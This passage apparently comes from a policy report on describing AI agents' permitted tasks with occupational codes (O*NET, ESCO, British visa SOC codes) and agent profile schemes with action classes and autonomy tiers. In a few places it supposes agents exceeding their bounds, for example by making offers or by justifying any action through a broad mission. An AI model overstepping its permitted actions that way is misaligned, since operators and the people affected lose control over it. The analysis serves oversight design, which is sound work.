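Models' confidence ratings don't help much either. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga collected them but didn't use them, because one provider's models reported high confidence for nearly everything. They also had to add a warning to the instructions because the models tended to rate any task in a prestigious occupation as difficult, even a surgeon dictating notes.

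The restriction ratings measure whether a rule stops a licensed professional from using AI to help with a task, so an operator can't copy them unchanged into a deployment bound. If a doctor may use AI to interpret a scan, the rating can be low because the doctor still makes the diagnosis. An agent working alone would need a separate rating, and many more tasks would probably be restricted.

The study also shows how much coders depend on context. O*NET's activity "Execute sales or other financial transactions" means handling cash for a worker in a casino cashier's cage but confirming orders by email for an online merchant. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga therefore gave the models a profile of the occupation along with each task and activity. Operators could likewise cite a detailed activity together with the O*NET task it comes from, so that readers would have to guess less about what it means.

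### What more coders can fix

Putka and colleagues explain why adding human experts does not always improve ratings. They study how AI affects occupations, not what an AI agent may do, but both judgments require knowledge of the job and of AI. A worker may misjudge what AI can do, and an AI specialist may miss what makes the job difficult. Averaging many experts' ratings removes individual quirks but not a gap in knowledge that they all share. Human ratings are also expensive to collect and update for more than 800 occupations.

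They propose asking several language models instead, running each one several times and combining the ratings. This would let O*NET separate error caused by a model's inconsistency between runs from error caused by disagreement between models. Running the same model more times reduces only the first kind.

Results from George Washington University suggest that the second problem is larger. When Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga removed most of the randomness from the models' answers, the spread of ratings hardly changed. They concluded that the remaining instability, about 10%, came from tasks that lie near a boundary.

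Putka and colleagues would also compare the ratings with earlier studies and, in some cases, with independent experts, because several models can agree on a wrong answer. They want O*NET to test any replacement model before using it. A company that uses a model to label its declarations would need to do the same, because the provider may withdraw that model while the declarations are still in force.

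When coders disagree about a task ID, somebody has to choose one, because IDs can't be averaged the way scores can. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño's rule of taking the lower rating suggests a cautious way to choose. If one coder thinks an O*NET task covers an action and another doesn't, the agent should not take the action until the operator has clarified the declaration.

### The most permissive plausible label

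These studies all assume that the coders want to find the right label. But an operator has reasons to want the broadest label it can defend. With a broad label, the agent stops less often and the operator doesn't have to revise its declaration whenever the work changes. After an accident, the operator can also argue more easily that the agent stayed within its bound. Several labels often fit, so the operator can choose among them without lying. If it uses a model to label its declarations, it could also try several models and keep the most convenient result.

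Kappa would not reveal whether operators choose labels that are too broad. Careless mistakes lower the agreement between coders, but if every operator chooses the broadest plausible label, their declarations will agree perfectly and all permit too much.

Operators could also be tempted to understate what their agents do. If banks or regulators became suspicious of the label "representation", a company whose agent negotiates with suppliers might call its work "advising". The agent would then exceed its bound whenever it made an offer.

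Published coding rules could limit both kinds of manipulation, but the rules that statisticians use would need changing. Under the SOC's coding guidelines, a worker who fits two occupations is assigned to the one that requires more skill. This is harmless when counting jobs, but if permissions followed the same rule, an agent that does some of a clerk's work and some of an accountant's would be allowed to do everything an accountant does.

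Rules for permissions should favour the narrower label when there is doubt. An operator would have to choose the narrowest entry that covers the intended work and list the actions it had in mind. Readers would interpret unclear wording against the operator, as courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it. Permission to "record the necessary information" would then not be enough for an agent to change a supplier's bank details. This rule would not restrict wording that is clearly too broad, and it would sometimes stop an agent from doing what its operator intended.

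The rules should also include decided cases, especially ones that fall just outside a label, since Hua and colleagues' coders agreed more once the definitions dealt with specific difficulties. Someone with no stake in the result could relabel a sample of declarations without seeing the operators' labels. If the operators' labels were broader than the checker's in most disagreements, bias would be a more likely explanation than carelessness. For automatic labelling, the rules could fix the models and instructions in advance so that operators could not choose lenient ones.

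## What vocabularies do existing permission schemes use?

Occupation codes already help determine what some people may do. A foreign worker on Britain's main work visa has permission to do one job, and that job must have a code from an official list. Employers have reasons to pick a convenient code, as an AI agent's operator would, so the government has rules for choosing codes and penalties for choosing the wrong one.

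### A work visa with an occupation code

The *Immigration Rules Appendix Skilled Worker*, from Britain's interior ministry, the Home Office, requires a Skilled Worker to have an offer of a specific job in an eligible occupation. The Home Office must have approved the employer as a sponsor. The sponsor assigns the worker a database record called a Certificate of Sponsorship. The Home Office's *Sponsor guidance Part 2* (2026) requires this record to include the job's title, description, salary, weekly hours, address, dates and occupation code.

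The codes come from SOC 2020, a British classification separate from the American SOC. *Skilled Worker visa* (2025), a government list, marks every code as higher skilled, medium skilled or ineligible. The Home Office's *Immigration Rules Appendix Skilled Occupations* gives a "going rate" of pay for each eligible code. According to the Home Office's *Workers and Temporary Workers* (2026), an applicant needs 70 points, and the code affects 40 of them, 20 for the job's skill level and 20 for its salary.

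The sponsor chooses the code and a government caseworker checks it. In its guidance for caseworkers, *Skilled worker* (2026), the Home Office accepts that more than one code may plausibly fit a job. Sponsors should choose the closest one, or the one containing the duties that will take most of the worker's time. If the choice is finely balanced, caseworkers should normally give the sponsor the benefit of the doubt.

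Choosing a code by time spent makes sense for a job but would be dangerous for an agent. If an agent spent 99% of its time matching invoices and 1% paying them, the code would describe the matching and leave out the payments, which most need a limit. Giving the operator the benefit of the doubt would also favour the broadest label it could defend.

Most disputes are about why the sponsor chose a code. The Home Office tells caseworkers to consider four motives for choosing a less appropriate one. The sponsor may want to make the job look skilled enough to be eligible, pay a lower going rate, or claim points available for certain listed occupations or for a relevant PhD.

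Caseworkers look beyond the wording of the job description and may consider whether the business needs the job, whether the applicant has the skills to do it, and how the sponsor has treated other workers. In a high-risk sector, a description that looks like a template used by other businesses can raise suspicion. The Home Office can ask for more information or put the application on hold while inspectors visit the sponsor. Someone checking an agent's label would likewise need the agent's logs and access settings as well as its description.

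### When the worker's duties change

The Home Office's *Sponsor guidance Part 3* (2026) requires sponsors to report a change in a worker's role or core duties within 10 working days if the occupation code stays the same. If the job moves to a different code, the worker has to apply for an updated visa unless they are in a graduate training programme, according to the government page *Update your visa if you change job or employer*.

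Even small changes to a job's duties can matter. The University of Oxford asks departments to discuss new duties with its immigration team in advance so the team can check whether the job still fits its occupation code. If a sponsored researcher wants to take on teaching, the university has to report it. The law firm Irwin Mitchell, in *A costly mismatch*, advises sponsors to consider whether a change needs reporting and whether it affects the code.

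The Home Office can punish a breach by reducing the number of certificates a sponsor may assign, or by suspending or revoking its licence. In spring 2026 it added a section to its sponsor guidance on matching roles with codes and job descriptions. The law firm Lewis Silkin says in a note to employers, *stricter sponsor guidance updates in spring 2026* (2026), that a mismatch between the certificate and the actual role is a mandatory ground for revocation. Part 2 of the Home Office guidance warns only that the ministry is "likely to take action" over unreported changes. In either case, the employer that chose the code risks losing its ability to sponsor anyone, so it has a strong reason to choose carefully.

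Operators would need to face a similar consequence for the label they choose. For instance, a bank could refuse to deal with agents whose operators had misdescribed them, or a contract could make the operator liable for the resulting losses.

### What else limits the worker

The code narrows the range of jobs, but most of the limit comes from the particular role on the certificate. The Home Office requires the worker to intend to do that role and no other job, except as the visa's conditions allow. The sponsor may not hire the worker out to fill another organisation's vacancy, even under the same code. The code doesn't forbid individual actions at work, so a sponsored programmer can occasionally answer the telephone without changing occupation.

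The Home Office's *Statement of changes to the Immigration Rules* (2025) also uses lists of codes to define which second jobs count as "supplementary employment" for some existing visa holders. Care workers in England need both an eligible code and an employer registered with the care regulator.

For certain research occupations, whether an applicant needs a security check depends on the code, their nationality, the type of sponsor and whether the job includes PhD-level research in a listed subject. This use of a code is promising for agents too. A company could require a security review of any agent with a payment-related label, without treating the label as permission to make payments.

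The scheme's codes changed in April 2024, and the Home Office tells caseworkers to use the most recent coding. When it raised the required skill level in July 2025, it kept separate lists of codes for workers already on the route. A company that follows O*NET's newest release would have to write its own transitional rules of this kind for its existing agents.

### Profiles for agents in finance

Banks have begun to face the same problem with software. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that no published standard specifies how to state what a deployed agent may do in a form that outsiders can test. It proposes a standard profile for each agent. The proposal is a working draft from a group at MLCommons, a non-profit best known for AI benchmarks.

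A profile claims that an agent works reliably within a boundary, which has five parts:

- S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

S(D) is the boundary of a deployment D, which is a particular model with its tools, credentials and settings. T is the agent's level of autonomy, and O is its operational design domain. A⁺ and A⁻ are the classes of action it may and may not take. C is the set of controls on it, such as spending caps and human approval.

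The claims about actions and domain can both be tested. The first fails if the agent's credentials allow a class of action outside A⁺, and the second fails if the agent keeps operating after leaving that domain. An O*NET label comes with no such test, so an operator would have to design one.

Autonomy has five tiers, from T0, where the agent only reads or suggests, to T4, where it acts within fixed limits without real-time approval. At T2, a person approves every important action, and at T3, the agent handles the whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain. Hsu and colleagues would assign the tier from evidence of how people use the agent. For example, an agent configured for T2 belongs in T3 if the logs show that staff approve everything without reading it. Two operators that cite the same O*NET task could use these tiers to show how much each agent decides for itself.

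### Fifty-two use cases

The operational design domain combines the use case with the data, customers, jurisdiction and cost of failure. Hsu and colleagues list 52 candidate use cases in nine business lines. Their appendix combines insurance and treasury, which leaves eight headings. Financial crime and compliance has the most use cases, with ten, and payments has four.

An agent should recognise when a request falls outside its use case, then refuse, stop or refer the request to a person. For example, an agent for market research (ODD.30) should refuse to take actions related to margin calls (ODD.34). A margin call is a demand that an investor provide more money or securities to cover possible losses on a position financed with borrowed money. Both use cases belong to the markets business line, so an agent with permission for the whole line could do both.

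Hsu and colleagues treat the list of 52 use cases as open because they expect to discover more and because each one has many versions. An agent that answers questions from retail customers in one country is in a different domain from one that serves companies in another. If each use case had three groups of customers, three levels of data sensitivity, three costs of failure and ten jurisdictions, a complete list would need 52 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 10 = 14,040 entries, about as many as ESCO has skills. Hsu and colleagues therefore want to standardise the fields that describe a domain and let each institution fill them in.

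An open list avoids some of the gaps in O*NET but loses part of the benefit of a controlled vocabulary. If two banks each add a use case for supplier invoices, they may give it different names or boundaries. This is likely, because none of the 52 use cases clearly covers paying suppliers' invoices. "Procurement and third-party review" and "financial close and reconciliation" are close, but an operator would have to broaden either one to include the invoice agent.

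### Twelve classes of action

The list of action classes is fixed, unlike the list of use cases. Hsu and colleagues order the classes roughly by how hard an action is to undo and how serious its consequences are. The table puts each of the 20 actions on the invoice agent's test list in the class closest to it.

| Class | How hard to undo | Intended actions | Unintended actions |
|---|---|---|---|
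| A1 Read | Not applicable | Read an invoice; look up an order | None |
| A2 Analyse | Not applicable | Check the arithmetic; compare invoice and order; choose an account | Reconcile a bank statement |
| A3 Draft for a person | Fully reversible | None | Prepare a payment for someone else to release |
| A4 Recommend or route | Fully reversible | Report a mismatch | None |
| A5 Write internal | Reversible | Attach an invoice to its entry | Change a supplier's bank details; add a supplier |
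| A6 Commit internal | Partly reversible | Post an invoice | Adjust the ledger; write off a debt; create a purchase order |
| A7 Communicate externally | Hard to reverse | None | Send an invoice to a customer; tell a supplier when it will be paid |
| A8 Transact within bounds | Partly reversible | None | None |
| A9 Move funds | Irreversible | None | Release a payment; process the payroll |
| A10 File with a regulator | Irreversible, with legal effect | None | Submit a tax form |
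| A11 Change access or infrastructure | Irreversible, and adds to the risk | None | None |
| A12 Delegate to other agents | Adds to the agent's capabilities | None | None |

The operator would permit A1, A2, A4, A5 and A6, which cover all eight intended actions but also six unintended ones, so over-permission is 6 of 14, or 43%. Over-permission is lower with the five O*NET tasks, at 30% on a narrow reading and 33% on a wide one, because they at least specify bookkeeping. Requiring each action to fit both a permitted class and one of the five tasks wouldn't improve on the tasks alone. On the narrow reading, the three unintended actions that the tasks admit all fall under permitted classes.

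The classes are more useful for prohibitions. O*NET had no suitable entry for forbidding the agent to pay suppliers, but an operator can do this in two words with A9, without also forbidding the agent to post invoices. With A12, an operator can forbid sub-agents without mentioning employees, which wasn't possible with O*NET's activity about assigning duties.

Changing a supplier's bank details is still a problem. It is an internal write, like attaching an invoice, so the operator can't forbid the whole class without blocking invoice attachments too. Reversibility is also a poor guide to the danger, because staff can restore the old account number in seconds but may never recover a payment sent to the new one.

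Hsu and colleagues also have to narrow a class in their examples. Their coding agent may do "selected A5" actions, namely opening a pull request (a proposal to change a program). The shared term identifies the kind of action, and the local wording limits which actions of that kind the agent may take.

### From a profile to a blocked payment

Another example is an agent that sorts out failed or unusual payments at a bank. The bank assigns it to tier T2 and permits it to read, analyse, draft and write internal records, but expressly forbids it to move funds or contact customers. The agent's credential refers to its profile, so the payments system it calls can check what the agent may do. When the agent tries to move funds, the bank's software blocks the attempt and records it. If the vendor releases a new model, the bank suspends the profile until it has retested the agent.

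An O*NET declaration would stay the same if the agent's model changed, although the new model might interpret the same instructions differently. In the draft's example of a coding agent, the profile expires within a month, or sooner if the model, tools or controls change materially. By contrast, some O*NET task data has gone several years without an update.

Each profile also has an assurance level, which indicates whether anyone has tested the operator's claims. At the first level, the institution compiles the profile from its own documents and settings. At the second, it tests the agent in its own environment, and at the third, an independent assessor runs the tests. Outsiders can use the level to judge how far to trust the stated limits, which they can't do from a task label.

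Hsu and colleagues have not yet shown that different people will apply the vocabulary consistently. They plan to have several reviewers classify the same example agents, and will count it a success if two institutions describe the same deployment in the same words. They also expect companies to prefer favourable classifications. To discourage this, they would treat any claim without evidence the same as having no profile.

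### A design domain for AI in general

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, had earlier proposed an operational design domain for all kinds of AI. She argued that nobody can assess a general-purpose model for every conceivable use, so assessors should examine each intended use separately, just as aviation authorities certify particular aircraft designs and have no standard assessment for a generic vehicle. She offers five categories for describing each use. The examples for the invoice agent are invented.

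| Category | What it covers | Example for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Application or domain | The field in which people use the system | Finance and economics |
| Users and agents | People who use, supervise or supply data to the system, or whom it affects | Accounts staff; suppliers' employees named on invoices |
| Vector | Parts of the system where harm can enter or spread, such as data and interfaces | A false invoice in the mailbox |
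| Protected characteristics | Traits such as age, disability and race | A supplier's name that suggests its owner's ethnic origin |
| Assets | Things the organisation needs to protect | Money; supplier records |

The 17 examples under "application or domain" are fields, such as law, human health, and finance and economics, rather than tasks. If a company limited its agent to "finance and economics", the agent could process invoices, trade shares and approve mortgages. Khlaaf encourages organisations to add finer subcategories, but each would then be writing its own vocabulary.

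Her other categories are a checklist for finding risks. A company wouldn't declare that its agent may operate on "race", but it should check whether the agent treats suppliers differently because of it. The category for people is the most useful for a deployment bound because it distinguishes nine roles for a human in the loop, including correcting the system and taking responsibility for it. A company that promises "human oversight" could use these roles to specify what the person is supposed to do. O*NET tasks describe what a worker does but not who must supervise an AI that does it instead.

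### A job description for an agent

Park (2026), in *Agentic Problem Frames*, starts from the instructions a manager gives a new employee. His "agentic job description" has five fields, which he fills in for two imagined agents, one that arranges business trips and one that monitors industrial equipment.

| Field | What it records | Travel assistant | Equipment manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission | The result to achieve | A complete itinerary with little effort from the employee | Safe equipment with few unplanned stoppages |
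| Workplace | The people and systems the agent deals with | The employee, company email and calendars, transport and hotel systems | Equipment sensors and controls, maintenance systems, site managers |
| Scope | The agent's authority and what it must not do | May make temporary bookings and submit draft payments within company limits; must block breaches of travel policy | May stop equipment in an emergency; may not restart it without authorisation or pay for parts without a manager's approval |
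| Operational context | Information and tools the agent receives as it works | Travel rules, past preferences, booking tools | Safety rules, failure records, ordering tools |
| Evaluation method | How to confirm that the work is done | A ticket arrives by email; the employee approves the itinerary | A sensor shows that the motor has stopped; a manager approves the report |

The workplace field resembles resource scoping, and the scope field comes closest to a deployment bound. The evaluation field has no counterpart in the occupational classifications. Park separates checking the facts from checking that the result is what someone wanted, and a person or another agent has to do the second check. The invoice agent's operator could require both, for example by having software confirm that an invoice is in the ledger and an accountant review a sample.

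Using the mission field as a permission is risky. Park advises writers to state a result, such as "Prevent accident", rather than an action, such as "Stop equipment", so that the agent has room to reason. But an agent could justify almost any action as a way to prevent an accident. The scope field must therefore override the mission, just as the limits had to override the O*NET entries in the invoice agent's declaration.

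Free-text fields can also contradict each other, leaving the permission unclear. The travel assistant's mission includes "autonomous reservation", but its scope allows only temporary bookings and draft payments. Its evaluation method checks for issued tickets, which usually exist only after someone has paid, so a reader can't be sure whether the agent may complete the purchase. Park's two examples are designs on paper, and he is looking for partners to test the method in practice.

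### The five requirements compared

The table compares these schemes with O*NET and ESCO on the five requirements for a vocabulary of permitted tasks.

| Vocabulary | Permits little beyond what the operator intends | Covers the agent's duties | Stable or traceable | Matches the size of agents' work | Different people apply it alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O*NET tasks | Partly; bundled verbs and vague objects | Good for established office work, weak for duties only agents have | Numbered releases, but an entry's text can change | Often near a skill file, far above a tool call | Uneven, with near-duplicate tasks |
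| ESCO skills | Poorly; names abilities, often broad ones | Wide, but no close match for comparing invoices with orders | Numbered versions, but links to occupations can change | Varies | Clear identifiers, but ambiguous descriptions |
| Hsu and colleagues: use cases and action classes | Good for prohibiting payments; weak among internal writes | Includes delegation; use cases only for finance | Profiles record versions; the list is still a draft | Classes fit tool calls, use cases fit workflows | Tests planned |
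| Khlaaf: design domain | Poorly at the top level | Wide, because its fields are so broad | Organisations may extend it | Far above a task | Subcategories overlap |
| Park: job description | As well as the author writes it | Anything the author can describe | Changes whenever the company edits it | Any size | No shared list of terms |

Vocabularies that can closely fit one company's agent rely on wording the company writes. Vocabularies with shared terms make comparison easier but leave important limits unstated. The twelve action classes are a partial exception. They are shared and useful for prohibitions, but they don't identify the subject of the work.

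### A local list with a shared code

An operator can write its own list of permitted actions and attach an O*NET or ESCO code to each entry for comparison only. The local list and the resource limits determine what the agent may do, even if a code conflicts with its entry.

| Company's own entry | Access that the company gives | O*NET task attached |
|---|---|---|
| Compare a supplier's invoice with its purchase order | Read invoices and orders | "Match order forms with invoices …" |
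| Post a matched invoice once; ask a manager first if it exceeds €5,000 | Add entries to the purchase ledger, but not edit or delete them | "Debit, credit, and total accounts …" |
| Report a mismatch to the accounts team | Send messages to that team only | "Reconcile or note and report discrepancies …" |
| Confirm that a supplier's AI agent is genuine | Read the register of approved suppliers | None |

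This looks like the repaired declaration for the invoice agent, but there the O*NET entries granted the permissions and the limits reduced them. If the operator forgot a limit, the agent could do everything else the O*NET wording covered. Here the O*NET entry grants nothing, so if the operator forgets to list an action, the agent has to stop and ask. This under-permission is inconvenient but easier to notice than an unwanted payment.

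Several weaknesses of the classifications also matter less. If O*NET rewords a task, the agent's bound stays the same and only the comparison needs updating. If someone chooses the wrong code, a search gives a wrong result, but the agent gains no new power. The company can leave the code blank for a duty that no occupation includes, so it has no reason to force a term to fit. It should still name the O*NET release that each code comes from.

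As in the repaired declaration, the codes let outsiders search for agents that do similar work. If a bank learned that criminals were tricking bookkeeping agents with false invoices, it could find the business customers that use such agents and ask whether theirs can change suppliers' bank details. A regulator could use the codes to count agents by type of work, and ESCO's labels would help when declarations are in several languages.

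Agents with the same code can have very different limits, so outsiders also need to read the local entries. Adding an action class and an autonomy tier would distinguish an agent that drafts ledger entries from one that posts them without review, but it would also give companies more labels to assign. If O*NET tasks prove too detailed to label consistently, a short list such as Hua and colleagues' 18 work activities might be enough for a first search. Specialist lists, such as Epoch AI's for AI research, could supply local entries so that companies don't have to write them all.

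The British visa already works much like this for people. Each certificate combines a shared code with a local job description, a workplace and an employer, and these details limit the worker more closely than the code does. But the code also affects eligibility and pay, so employers have a reason to choose it strategically. There would be less reason to do this with a code used only for comparison. That could change if banks charged more for agents with certain codes, or if regulators inspected those agents more often. Someone would then have to check the codes, as caseworkers do for visas.

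For agents, parts of the design exist separately. The Manus marketplace attaches O*NET occupation codes to skills. Hsu and colleagues combine local limits with shared terms and have a plan for testing them in financial institutions, but their profiles do not require an occupation code. A trial of the full design could add O*NET codes to such profiles and measure whether outsiders find comparable agents faster and how often the codes mislead them.
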